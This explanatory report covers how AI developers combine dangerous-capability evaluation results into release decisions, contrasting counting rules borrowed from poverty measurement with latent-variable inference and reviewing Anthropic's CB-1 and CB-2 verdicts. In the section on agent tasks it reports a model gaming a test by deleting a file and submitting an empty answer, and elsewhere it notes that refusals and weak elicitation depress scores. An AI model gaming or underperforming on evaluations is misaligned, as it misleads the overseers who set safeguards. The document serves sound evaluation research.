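# Counting rules and latent-variable models for combining dangerous-capability evaluations into one release decision

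## What is being combined, and for what decision?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as assisting the development of a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Before releasing a new model, developers usually run several of these tests for each kind of harm, and the results often disagree. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model or hold it until stronger safeguards are ready. The release gate is the rule that turns all the results into that one decision. A gate can count how many tests gave a worrying result, or it can treat the results as imperfect evidence and compute how likely the model is to be dangerous.

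### From a feared harm to a threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in designing an evaluation through an invented case, in which an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official first settles how the results will feed into the decision, and then which threat matters, in this case insiders who already work at the plant. Next, the official identifies the ability that would make the difference to those insiders, which is moving from one machine to another inside the network, since they can already program. Finally, the official sets the level at which that ability becomes dangerous, which in this case is code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time.

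That level is the capability threshold. Developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies, mostly in words. Anthropic describes one, called CB-1, in the September 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and deploy them.

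A capability threshold is a proxy for harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a risk threshold, which would limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but they find estimates of AI risk so unreliable that they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Estimating risk remains difficult. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes deriving common misuse thresholds from expected harm and arrives at a minimum threshold for cyber risk. For biology, it lists expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage as a key missing input.

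### Four kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a set of knowledge questions. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test asks multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. It is less clear what such a score means for work in a laboratory. Gekker and colleagues point out that on a similar test, a model can guess the right answer or eliminate the wrong ones, and it then gets the same score as if it had understood the question.

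In an agent task, the model gets tools and a job of many steps, such as planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, or breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic set its threshold at 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Small choices in the set-up change what an agent task measures. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test of finding software flaws. If the flaw appears in the training data, the model may remember the solution, and if the model has internet access, it may look the flaw up. Cutting the connection prevents the lookup but makes the test unrealistic, since real attackers are online. Models also find shortcuts. One AI system, asked to reproduce the contents of a file, deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score.

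In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, no help beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, the insight of a world-leading expert. Two of its chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A single exercise can also produce conflicting evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on a later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. There, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario called the task impossible in the time allowed without the model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

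A human uplift trial compares people who work with an AI to a control group who work without it, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

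Trials at a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a study in which AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus by 4.7. The guide contrasts this study with the laboratory trial because it tested writing a protocol, not producing anything. A developer with both kinds of trial could have one result that flags a threat and another that does not flag the same threat.

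### Why every score is a proxy

Researchers cannot test a dangerous capability directly, because that would mean letting volunteers build a weapon. They use safe stand-in tasks instead, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on these does not always predict performance on the dangerous task. It proposes that researchers first show that a stand-in predicts results on similar tasks, and gives an R² above 0.25 as an example of strong prediction. A stand-in could meet that standard and still leave almost three quarters of the variation in those results unexplained.

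Evaluation scores can understate a model's ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists missing tools, conflicting prompts, rigid scoring and needless refusals among the reasons why a capable model fails. The remedy is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's full ability. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's early tests, Phuong (2024) reported that a few weeks of elicitation raised scores by about 30%. Zhang's novices also left some of the models' ability unused, since the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help.

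Scores can also be wrong in both directions at once. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic says the automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and accept some designs that would not yield a functional virus. Repeating such a test does not correct these errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability it is supposed to measure.

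So developers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and to be cautious it treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and they too applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

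### Status, flags and errors

A model's hidden status is whether it has in fact reached the capability threshold. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical analysis of release gates, likewise treats this status as a property of the model that tests detect only imperfectly. Treating the status as yes or no is a simplification, since ability comes in degrees, but the safety policy already makes that simplification by setting a threshold.

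Each evaluation result is an indicator, a sign of a capability that nobody can observe directly. Each evaluation has an indicator cutoff, and a score at or beyond it, on the dangerous side, is a flag. If Anthropic's marks for notable performance are the cutoffs, Mythos 5.1 has flags on the virology questions and both long virology tasks. It has none on the DNA test, where it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten and even the lower level of concern required all ten.

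A miss clears a model that has the dangerous capability, and a false alarm flags or holds a model that lacks it. Both errors can occur in a single evaluation or in the whole gate, and the gate's error rates can differ greatly from those of the individual evaluations. A miss can put a dangerous model into use. False alarms keep useful models from people, and Gekker and colleagues add that they also erode trust in the evaluations, which then have less influence when a real danger appears.

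From here on, the evaluations under a single gate must all concern the same threat. Pollanen notes that a rule that tolerates some failed tests does not justify waiving requirements that are each mandatory. A clean result on virology does not offset a flag on hacking, so each threat needs its own gate.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has five evaluations of one threat. Each flags a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and a harmless model with probability 0.1, where "harmless" means only that the model is below the capability threshold for this threat. One in ten candidate models is dangerous. These numbers are hypothetical and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

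Suppose also, for now, that the evaluations err independently. Among dangerous models, a miss on one evaluation does not make a miss on another more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among harmless models. Five evaluations that each either flag a model or don't can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of results. A release gate assigns each pattern to release or hold.

### Two reasons why evaluations agree

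Even with independent errors, the five results do not look independent to someone who sees only the scores. Pick a candidate at random, and any one evaluation flags it with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Now look only at candidates that the first evaluation has flagged. The second evaluation flags 43% of them:

(0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1²) / 0.17 = 0.073 / 0.17 ≈ 0.43

The first flag makes it more likely that the candidate is dangerous. Dangerous models tend to score high on all five evaluations, so the other flags become more likely too. This correlation is signal, because without it the evaluations would not be detecting a common danger.

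The other reason is shared error, which arises when a common cause moves many results at once. Weak elicitation is the clearest case. If the prompts are poor or the model refuses to cooperate, every score drops together, and five low scores are hardly better evidence than one. With Mythos 5.1, refusals tended to lower the results of Anthropic's red-teaming, uplift trials and automated CB-1 tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without the harmlessness safeguards. Shared error can also raise scores, for example when the training data contain the answers to several public tests.

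This second kind is called within-class correlation, the tendency of evaluations to err together among models that share the same hidden status (dangerous or not). It can badly weaken a gate, and it can't be detected from a table of scores alone. Pollanen explains that across a mixed group of models, differences in overall quality raise the correlation between tests, whether or not the tests share any flaws. To separate these two sources of correlation, someone has to know which models are dangerous and check for correlation within the dangerous and non-dangerous groups separately.

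### Counting and inference

Under a counting rule, the developer holds the model when at least k of the n evaluations flag it. With k = 1, known as the union rule, any single flag holds the model. The best-known rule of this form was developed by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster to measure poverty. A household counts as poor when it is deprived on enough indicators, such as schooling or clean water, and some indicators may weigh more than others. Poverty measures flag scores below a cutoff and capability tests flag scores above one, but the flags are counted the same way. The developer has to justify the choice of k, but can apply the rule without knowing how often each evaluation is wrong or how common dangerous models are, and an outsider can check the result by hand.

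Inference estimates the hidden status from the flags using a latent-variable model, a statistical model that explains observed indicators by an unobserved quantity. Diagnostic medicine, as Pollanen notes, has long studied how to combine imperfect tests, and uses such models when the tests err together. In the running example, the calculation would start from a 10% probability that the candidate is dangerous, then raise it for each flag and lower it for each clean result. The size of these changes depends on the evaluations' error rates and, in general, on their within-class correlation, so the developer needs figures for all of these first. The developer must then decide how high a probability is too high for release, which depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

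## How do developers combine evaluation results today?

Anthropic sets numerical cutoffs for many individual tests, but its September 2026 system card contains no formula for combining the results on chemical and biological weapons into a verdict. Staff weigh the results together and publish their reasons. The company once used something very close to a counting rule for a test of autonomy, but later dropped it.

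### The newest verdicts

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply to use Mythos for research in those fields. In practice, the release decision has more than two outcomes because a developer can release one version widely and restrict another.

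In biology, the hardest question was whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the participants' plans would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and thinks most such decisions are good, but calls the method "vibes". Anthropic gathers data, the numbers rise with each model, and the company decides whether they have risen enough. Mowshowitz asks how high the number would have had to be for the model to cross the threshold. A counting rule would have required Anthropic to set that number before the exercise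 began.

For smaller models, Anthropic mostly reasons by comparison with stronger ones. Anthropic (2026) explains in its online model summaries that it used only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risk, because the model is not at the frontier. It estimated that Haiku 5.5 was well below three stronger models in this area. None of those three had reached CB-2, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 had not either.

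Judging weaker models by comparison with the strongest one saves a lot of testing. It works if the models rank in the same order on every ability that matters, but they don't quite. For example, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic gave this little weight because Haiku 5.5 struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to complete long research tasks. Also, if developers miss a dangerous capability in the strongest model, they may miss it in the weaker ones too.

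### Cutoffs for single tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 contains the fullest account of the cutoffs. For CB-1, the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, three of the four automated results described earlier were flags. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, but it did not give the number of flags as the reason.

However, the DNA screening test itself uses a count, with the cutoff set at the maximum. Even the lower level of concern requires success with all ten pathogens, so a model that succeeded with nine would get the same verdict as one that succeeded with none. The higher level requires success with every method, not just one.

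The table gives some of the cutoffs for other risks.

| Test | Risk | Cutoff | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how RNA sequences score in an unnamed experiment | Novel weapons | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants, with a second cutoff at the best participant | Above the first cutoff |
| Designing new RNA sequences that score highly | Novel weapons | Same two cutoffs | Above the first cutoff |
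| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | Novel weapons | Average above ESM-2, an AI model trained on proteins | Above |
| CoBench, finding the causes of past engineering problems at Anthropic | Automated AI research | 85% | Below |
| Running an online influence campaign | Manipulation | Range of scores associated with the higher of two risk tiers | Inside the range |

Anthropic classed the influence campaign result as inconclusive. The test appears saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top to be distinguished, and the people being influenced were simulated. Those are reasonable grounds for doubting the test. But a counting rule would have included the flag unless Anthropic had dropped the test beforehand. Because the company used judgement instead, it could discount the flag after seeing the score.

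Anthropic describes its cyberattack tiers in words. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself and develops new offensive capabilities. One test, ExploitBench, breaks an attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into 16 measurable steps and uses 41 real vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber results of any model Anthropic had released. The company kept it in Tier 1, noting that it had not yet seen novel offensive capability, but added safeguards because the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

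### Two conditions for autonomy

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does have an explicit rule, but the rule combines two conditions, not a set of test results. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

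The evidence for each condition is of several kinds. For the replacement condition, the most significant factor was that staff had used Mythos 5.1 heavily in their own work and did not find it close to replacing them. CoBench results supported this, since even Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later in September, scored only 55.8%. Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated tests of AI research because recent models have passed the highest human scores on them.

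To assess acceleration, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It also tracks a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic fits the index with item response theory, a kind of latent-variable model that estimates an underlying ability from test results. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00), and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 160.73. Anthropic uses the index to follow general ability over time, but not to compute the probability that a model has crossed a threshold.

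METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days and reviewed its scores on 212 benchmarks. It concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, because its research judgement was still worse than experts'. Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold of a twofold speedup in research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision and cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. Whether to treat the threshold as crossed depends on how much worse it would be to miss a real crossing than to raise a false alarm, and comparing the estimate with 2 does not take that into account.

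### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set cutoffs for individual tests and left the final decision to people, at least in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set "indicators" for its automated tests, which are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Further evidence could come from "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations to the company's leaders.

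Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used alert thresholds, set so that a test would give warning before a model reached a critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. Developers can set an alert threshold cautiously because crossing it commits them only to investigating further or preparing safeguards. Blocking release at the same score would produce many more false alarms with serious consequences.

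### An early counting rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, covered the danger that a model might copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. The company tested for this with a set of tasks. A model passed a task if it solved it at least 10% of the time, and the overall threshold was passing half of the tasks. This was a dual-cutoff rule, though the policy didn't call it that, with one cutoff for the success rate on each task and another for the number of tasks passed.

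The 10% cutoff was low because a model that succeeds only occasionally can try again. Requiring the model to reach that cutoff on half of the tasks meant that one odd success would not trigger the rule. How far the model exceeded the cutoff on a task did not affect the count. With ten tasks, for example, a model that solved five of them 10% of the time and never solved the rest would trigger the rule with an average success rate of 5%. A model that always solved four tasks and never solved the other six would not trigger it, despite an average of 40%.

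The policy's arithmetic was clearer than the consequences of crossing the line. In 2024 a critic argued that, under the policy, crossing it was enough to put a model at ASL-3, the next of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which called for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's evaluation report from that May treated the same line as a "yellow line", a warning set some distance below the real threshold. The critic accused the company of weakening its commitment without formally amending the policy, but withdrew the charge in October, accepting that the wording was ambiguous and had not really made that commitment. No model had reached the line by the time a new version of the policy replaced the old thresholds that month, so Anthropic never had to settle the question.

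The dispute is useful for anyone designing a release gate because outsiders could check both cutoffs but could not tell whether a model that crossed them would be held, given stronger safeguards or just tested further.

### From ruling out danger to judging it

Anthropic could usually rule out a danger in its early models by pointing to poor test results. With Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Although it had not established that the model had done so, it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

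Six months later, Anthropic faced the same problem one level up. According to a blog post on the release, *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), benchmarks alone could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached ASL-4, a level defined partly as the ability to raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. This time Anthropic did not apply the higher level as a precaution. It concluded from expert judgement and surveys of its own staff that the model had not reached ASL-4. It is hard to see how a single rule could have produced both decisions, since the benchmarks were inconclusive both times.

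Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model evaluated under it. *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card, describes less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports that cover all its models together. When discussing the new policy, it acknowledged that a model may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity" where tests are largely inconclusive.

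The thresholds have also changed. According to *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, a model used to cross CB-2 if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current definition requires the model to replace scarce specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to meet, and objects that a lack of top specialists is only one of many barriers to making such a weapon. Calling it strictly harder is a slight overstatement, because the wording in the Mythos 5.1 card no longer requires harm on a scale beyond COVID-19. But a model that greatly helps second-rank experts without replacing first-rank ones could have met the old definition and would not meet the new one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists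 the thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research among the changes to its policy since the previous report.

### The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1

The decision on Mythos 5.1 is a good one to follow closely, because the automated tests and the human experts pointed in different directions.

In the RNA exercise, Mythos 5.1 received a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that was not described to it. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score higher. The comparison group was 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On prediction, the model scored above the group's 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in that market on this kind of task. In the virus-shell test, the model had to predict which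 of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy would assemble properly. It did better from its own knowledge than ESM-2.

The experts who worked with the model were less impressed. Biology red-teamers gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with its help, but their plans were rated only marginally feasible.

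An exercise on protecting crops gave a more ambiguous result. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to develop a defence against an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did marginally better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. If CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists, this looks like evidence that Mythos 5.1 had begun to replace them, at least for a defensive plan on paper. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, but noted that specialists still caught technical problems the model missed.

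Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2 because of four weaknesses, each of which it considers disqualifying:

- It rarely had original ideas and tended to return to the same design.
- It had poor strategic judgement, accepting weak plans and presenting them too optimistically.
- It sometimes misrepresented what earlier research had found.
- It gave confident estimates that were really guesses, and planned work that ignored limits on space and staff.

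Better prompts and tools helped somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. The experts used a version of the model without harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the verdict.

A counting rule could have led the developer to hold or release Mythos 5.1, depending on k, the number of flags required to hold it. If the three automated results for novel weapons are three indicators and the expert ratings are a fourth, with the cutoff at "world-leading expert", the model has three flags out of four. The developer would hold it if k is 3 or less and release it if k is 4. Anthropic's reasoning is closest to k = 4, since it describes the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. Two of the three flags come from the same RNA exercise, so the three together are weaker evidence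 than three independent flags would be.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2, but they thought the verdict depended too much on the subjective ratings of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the RNA exercise, where human participants had up to three hours and the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. METR had assessed the model's research abilities, but Anthropic had reported no comparable outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

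The small expert panel matters more here than it would in a gate with many equally weighted flags, because the experts effectively decide the outcome once all the automated tests have crossed their first cutoffs. An error the experts share, such as not knowing how to get the model to perform at its best, would directly affect the release decision.

### One missing piece, and levels in between

A critic of Anthropic's similar verdict on the earlier Claude Mythos 5 noted more generally that partial evidence of danger can always be called suggestive but insufficient, even by people acting in good faith. CB-2 describes an end state, in which a team can get all the way to a novel weapon with the model's help. A developer therefore needs evidence about nearly the whole process to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it has not.

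An example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a weapon requires five abilities, a model has all five, and a separate test detects each one with probability 0.8. If the tests err independently, the chance that all five come out positive is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About two times out of three, at least one ability appears to be missing and the model seems to fall short. If a model really lacks a required ability, that is a good reason to think the danger is lower, but it is a mistake to treat a failed test as proof that the ability is missing.

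The critic proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would have a measurable trigger, such as how much time the model saves in an uplift trial or how much people must correct its work. The developer would commit in advance to the safeguards for each level. Evidence that a bottleneck is getting easier would then be enough to call for stronger safeguards, and the developer would have to justify not adding them.

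Anthropic's latest figures can illustrate such a trigger. If the company had set a warning level at ten working days of effort saved, Opus 5.5 would have stayed below it at 8.4 days and Mythos 5.2 would have crossed it at 15. The ten-day level is hypothetical, and the critic does not propose specific levels. A graders' estimate from one exercise is also a weak basis for a commitment. Still, a trigger of this kind would specify which number matters, which is what Mowshowitz asked.

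Anthropic already uses something like an intermediate level. It gives models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 expanded safeguards that restrict biology research with both good and harmful uses, although it judges that neither model has reached CB-2. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the narrower safeguards it used for Opus 5. Anthropic has not published a trigger for moving from one set of safeguards to the other.

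### The case for discretion

Discretion has advantages over a fixed rule. People can notice that a saturated test is no longer informative and give it less weight, whereas a count keeps including it. They can also respond to something that no test was designed to measure. Experts found most of the weaknesses that decided the CB-2 verdict by working with the model over many steps, and short automated tests may not capture these weaknesses.

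Developers can also use judgement to be stricter than a rule would be. The safeguards on Opus 4 and the expanded safeguards on the Mythos models both went beyond what a confirmed threshold required. This flexibility may be needed more in biology than in cybersecurity. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that cyber experts had long warned of the milestones on the way to useful attacks, whereas policymakers may not know what should count as dangerous in biology. A developer that sets a cutoff too early could therefore base it on the wrong thing.

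But the same freedom lets a company explain away an inconvenient result, and companies have commercial reasons to release. Even a company acting in good faith can go wrong by comparing each new model with the last, since each modest improvement can look acceptable on its own. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that keep these models below the threshold, and is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch the change in advance.

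## How does the dual-cutoff rule decide, and what can a count not express?

A developer can give up some of this discretion by fixing a few numbers before testing starts. The dual-cutoff rule needs a cutoff and a weight for each test, and a cutoff for the total. But a total does not show which flags occurred together, and some harms depend on the combination.

### From scores to a verdict

Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, divide the measurement of poverty into two jobs. Identification settles which people are poor, and aggregation then summarises poverty in a whole population. A gate that judges one model needs only identification, which takes four steps:

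1. Set an indicator cutoff for each evaluation.
2. Record a 1 for each evaluation that flags the model and a 0 for each that does not. Five evaluations might give (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).
3. Give each evaluation a weight and add up the weights of the flags. In symbols, the weighted count is c = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ, where each g is the 0 or 1 and each w is a weight.
4. Hold the model if c is at least k.

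If every weight is 1, c is the number of flags. Analysts often scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and k is then a share of the total. With four equally weighted tests, a cutoff of 0.5 is the same as a cutoff of two flags.

The union rule (k = 1) and the intersection rule (k = n) are the two extremes. Under the intersection rule, the developer holds a model only if every test flags it. Alkire and Foster find both rules too blunt for measuring poverty when there are many indicators. The union rule tends to count most of the population as poor, including people whose single deprivation reflects something other than poverty. The intersection rule leaves out a person who is deprived in everything except health.

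A release gate has both problems. In the running example of five independent tests, the union rule would hold back 41% of harmless models (1 − 0.9⁵), and the intersection rule would release 67% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.8⁵).

Researchers used cutoffs between the extremes long before 2009. Alkire and Foster mention a 1985 study of Britain that required at least three deprivations out of 26, and a UNICEF report on child poverty that required two. Alkire and Foster turned this practice into a general method and worked out its properties.

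### One household and one model

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) applies the rule in its global Multidimensional Poverty Index. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people and counts 1.2 billion (18.9%) as poor. The table lists the ten indicators as Alkire, Mishra and colleagues defined them in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (2025). The last column shows a hypothetical household from a worked example by Alkire, Foster and colleagues in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*. The example is older than some of the definitions but uses the same weights.

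| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight | Example household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | Any member under 70 is undernourished | 3/18 | Deprived |
| Health | Child mortality | A child in the household died in the past five years | 3/18 | Not deprived |
| Education | Years of schooling | No eligible member has completed six years | 3/18 | Not deprived |
| Education | School attendance | A child of school age, up to class 8, is not attending | 3/18 | Not deprived |
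| Living standards | Cooking fuel | It cooks with solid fuel, such as wood or dung | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Living standards | Sanitation | Its toilet is inadequate or shared | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Living standards | Drinking water | Safe water is unavailable or at least 30 minutes away, round trip | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Living standards | Electricity | It has none | 1/18 | Deprived |
| Living standards | Housing | The floor, roof or walls are of inadequate material | 1/18 | Not deprived |
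| Living standards | Assets | It has no car or truck and at most one item such as a radio or bicycle | 1/18 | Not deprived |

The household's score is 3/18 + 4/18 = 7/18. The cutoff is one third, or 6/18, so everyone in the household counts as poor. Another household in the same example has lost a child and cooks with solid fuel, but has no other deprivation. Its score is 4/18, so its members do not count as poor.

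The same steps work for Claude Mythos 5.1 and the four automated tests for CB-1, although Anthropic did not combine the results this way. The virology questions and both long virology tasks flagged the model, but the DNA screening test did not, so the flags are (1, 1, 1, 0). With equal weights, the score is 3/4.

A developer might object that the two long tasks are so similar that they should not count twice. The global index addresses this by dividing the weight first among dimensions and then among the indicators in each. Here, the virology questions, the long tasks and the DNA test would each get a third, and each long task would get a sixth. The model's score falls to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. A developer that holds models scoring 0.7 or more would hold this one under equal weights but release it under nested weights, on the same evidence.

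### What happens to the scores

The rule works with ordinal scores, which rank results without measuring the distances between them. Anthropic's scale for expert red-teaming is ordinal, since a 4 means more help than a 2 but not twice as much. Averages of such ratings depend on the arbitrary numbers used to label the levels. Suppose two experts rate model X at 2 and 2, and model Y at 0 and 3. Model X has the higher average. If the company relabels level 3 as 10, model Y has the higher average, even though the experts' judgments are the same. With a cutoff at that level, model X has no flags and model Y has one under either labelling.

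The dual-cutoff rule lets a developer combine an expert rating, a success rate and an estimate of time saved into one count without deciding how many rating points are worth ten percentage points of success rate.

However, the rule also ignores how far a score exceeds its cutoff, as Anthropic's early rule for autonomy did. Mythos 5.1 scored only 0.01 above the 0.80 cutoff on one of the long tasks, and that flag counts as much as the one on the virology questions, where it scored more than twice the cutoff. Alkire and Foster offer population measures that include the depth of each deprivation, which require the distances between scores to be meaningful. But these measures don't change the identification step, so depth never affects who is counted as poor.

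Alkire and Foster call the rule "deprivation focused", meaning that improving an achievement already above its cutoff does not change whether a person is poor. A large income, for example, cannot make up for a lack of schooling. Similarly, in a gate, a very reassuring result on one test cannot offset a flag on another. A clean result adds nothing to the count, which may leave the total below k, but a result far below the cutoff helps no more than one just below it. If the gate used an average instead, a developer could dilute a flag by adding a test on which the model does very badly.

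Developers instead have an incentive to lower scores that are just above a cutoff. A developer gains nothing by making a model worse at a test that did not flag it, but can gain a lot by moving a score from just above the cutoff to just below it, such as from 0.81 to 0.79.

The rule's decisions are easy to trace. With k = 3, a developer that holds back Mythos 5.1 can name the three tests that raised flags, and an outsider can see that removing any one flag would reverse the decision. The developer should publish the whole pattern of flags, not just each test's share of the total. Permanyer and Riffe (2015), in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, criticise poverty reports that list how much each indicator contributes, because this hides which deprivations people suffer together. People who lack both income and schooling may need a different policy from people who lack income and health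 insurance.

The aggregation half of the method has little use in a gate. It produces the headcount ratio H (the share of people who are poor) and the intensity A (the average score among the poor). Their product is the adjusted headcount ratio, M₀. The example household above is one of four in an exercise where H is 0.80, A is 0.563 and M₀ is 0.45. For a single model, H can only be 0 or 1, and M₀ is either 0 or the model's own score.

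Alkire and Foster prefer M₀ to H because H does not change when a poor person suffers a further deprivation. A gate's verdict likewise does not change when a model that already has k flags gets another. A developer that wants to distinguish a narrow hold from an overwhelming one therefore has to report the score along with the verdict.

### Choosing the weights and k

Alkire and Foster treat the choice of weights as a value judgement that should be open to public debate. The 2025 note by Alkire and colleagues explains that the global index weights its three dimensions equally because they are roughly equally important for policy. Living standards therefore has only a third of the weight, even though it has six of the ten indicators. A gate also needs weights set by dimension if a developer has, for example, five tests of virology knowledge and one of practical planning. If each test had equal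 weight and k were 3, the virology results alone could be enough to hold a model, but the planning result alone could not.

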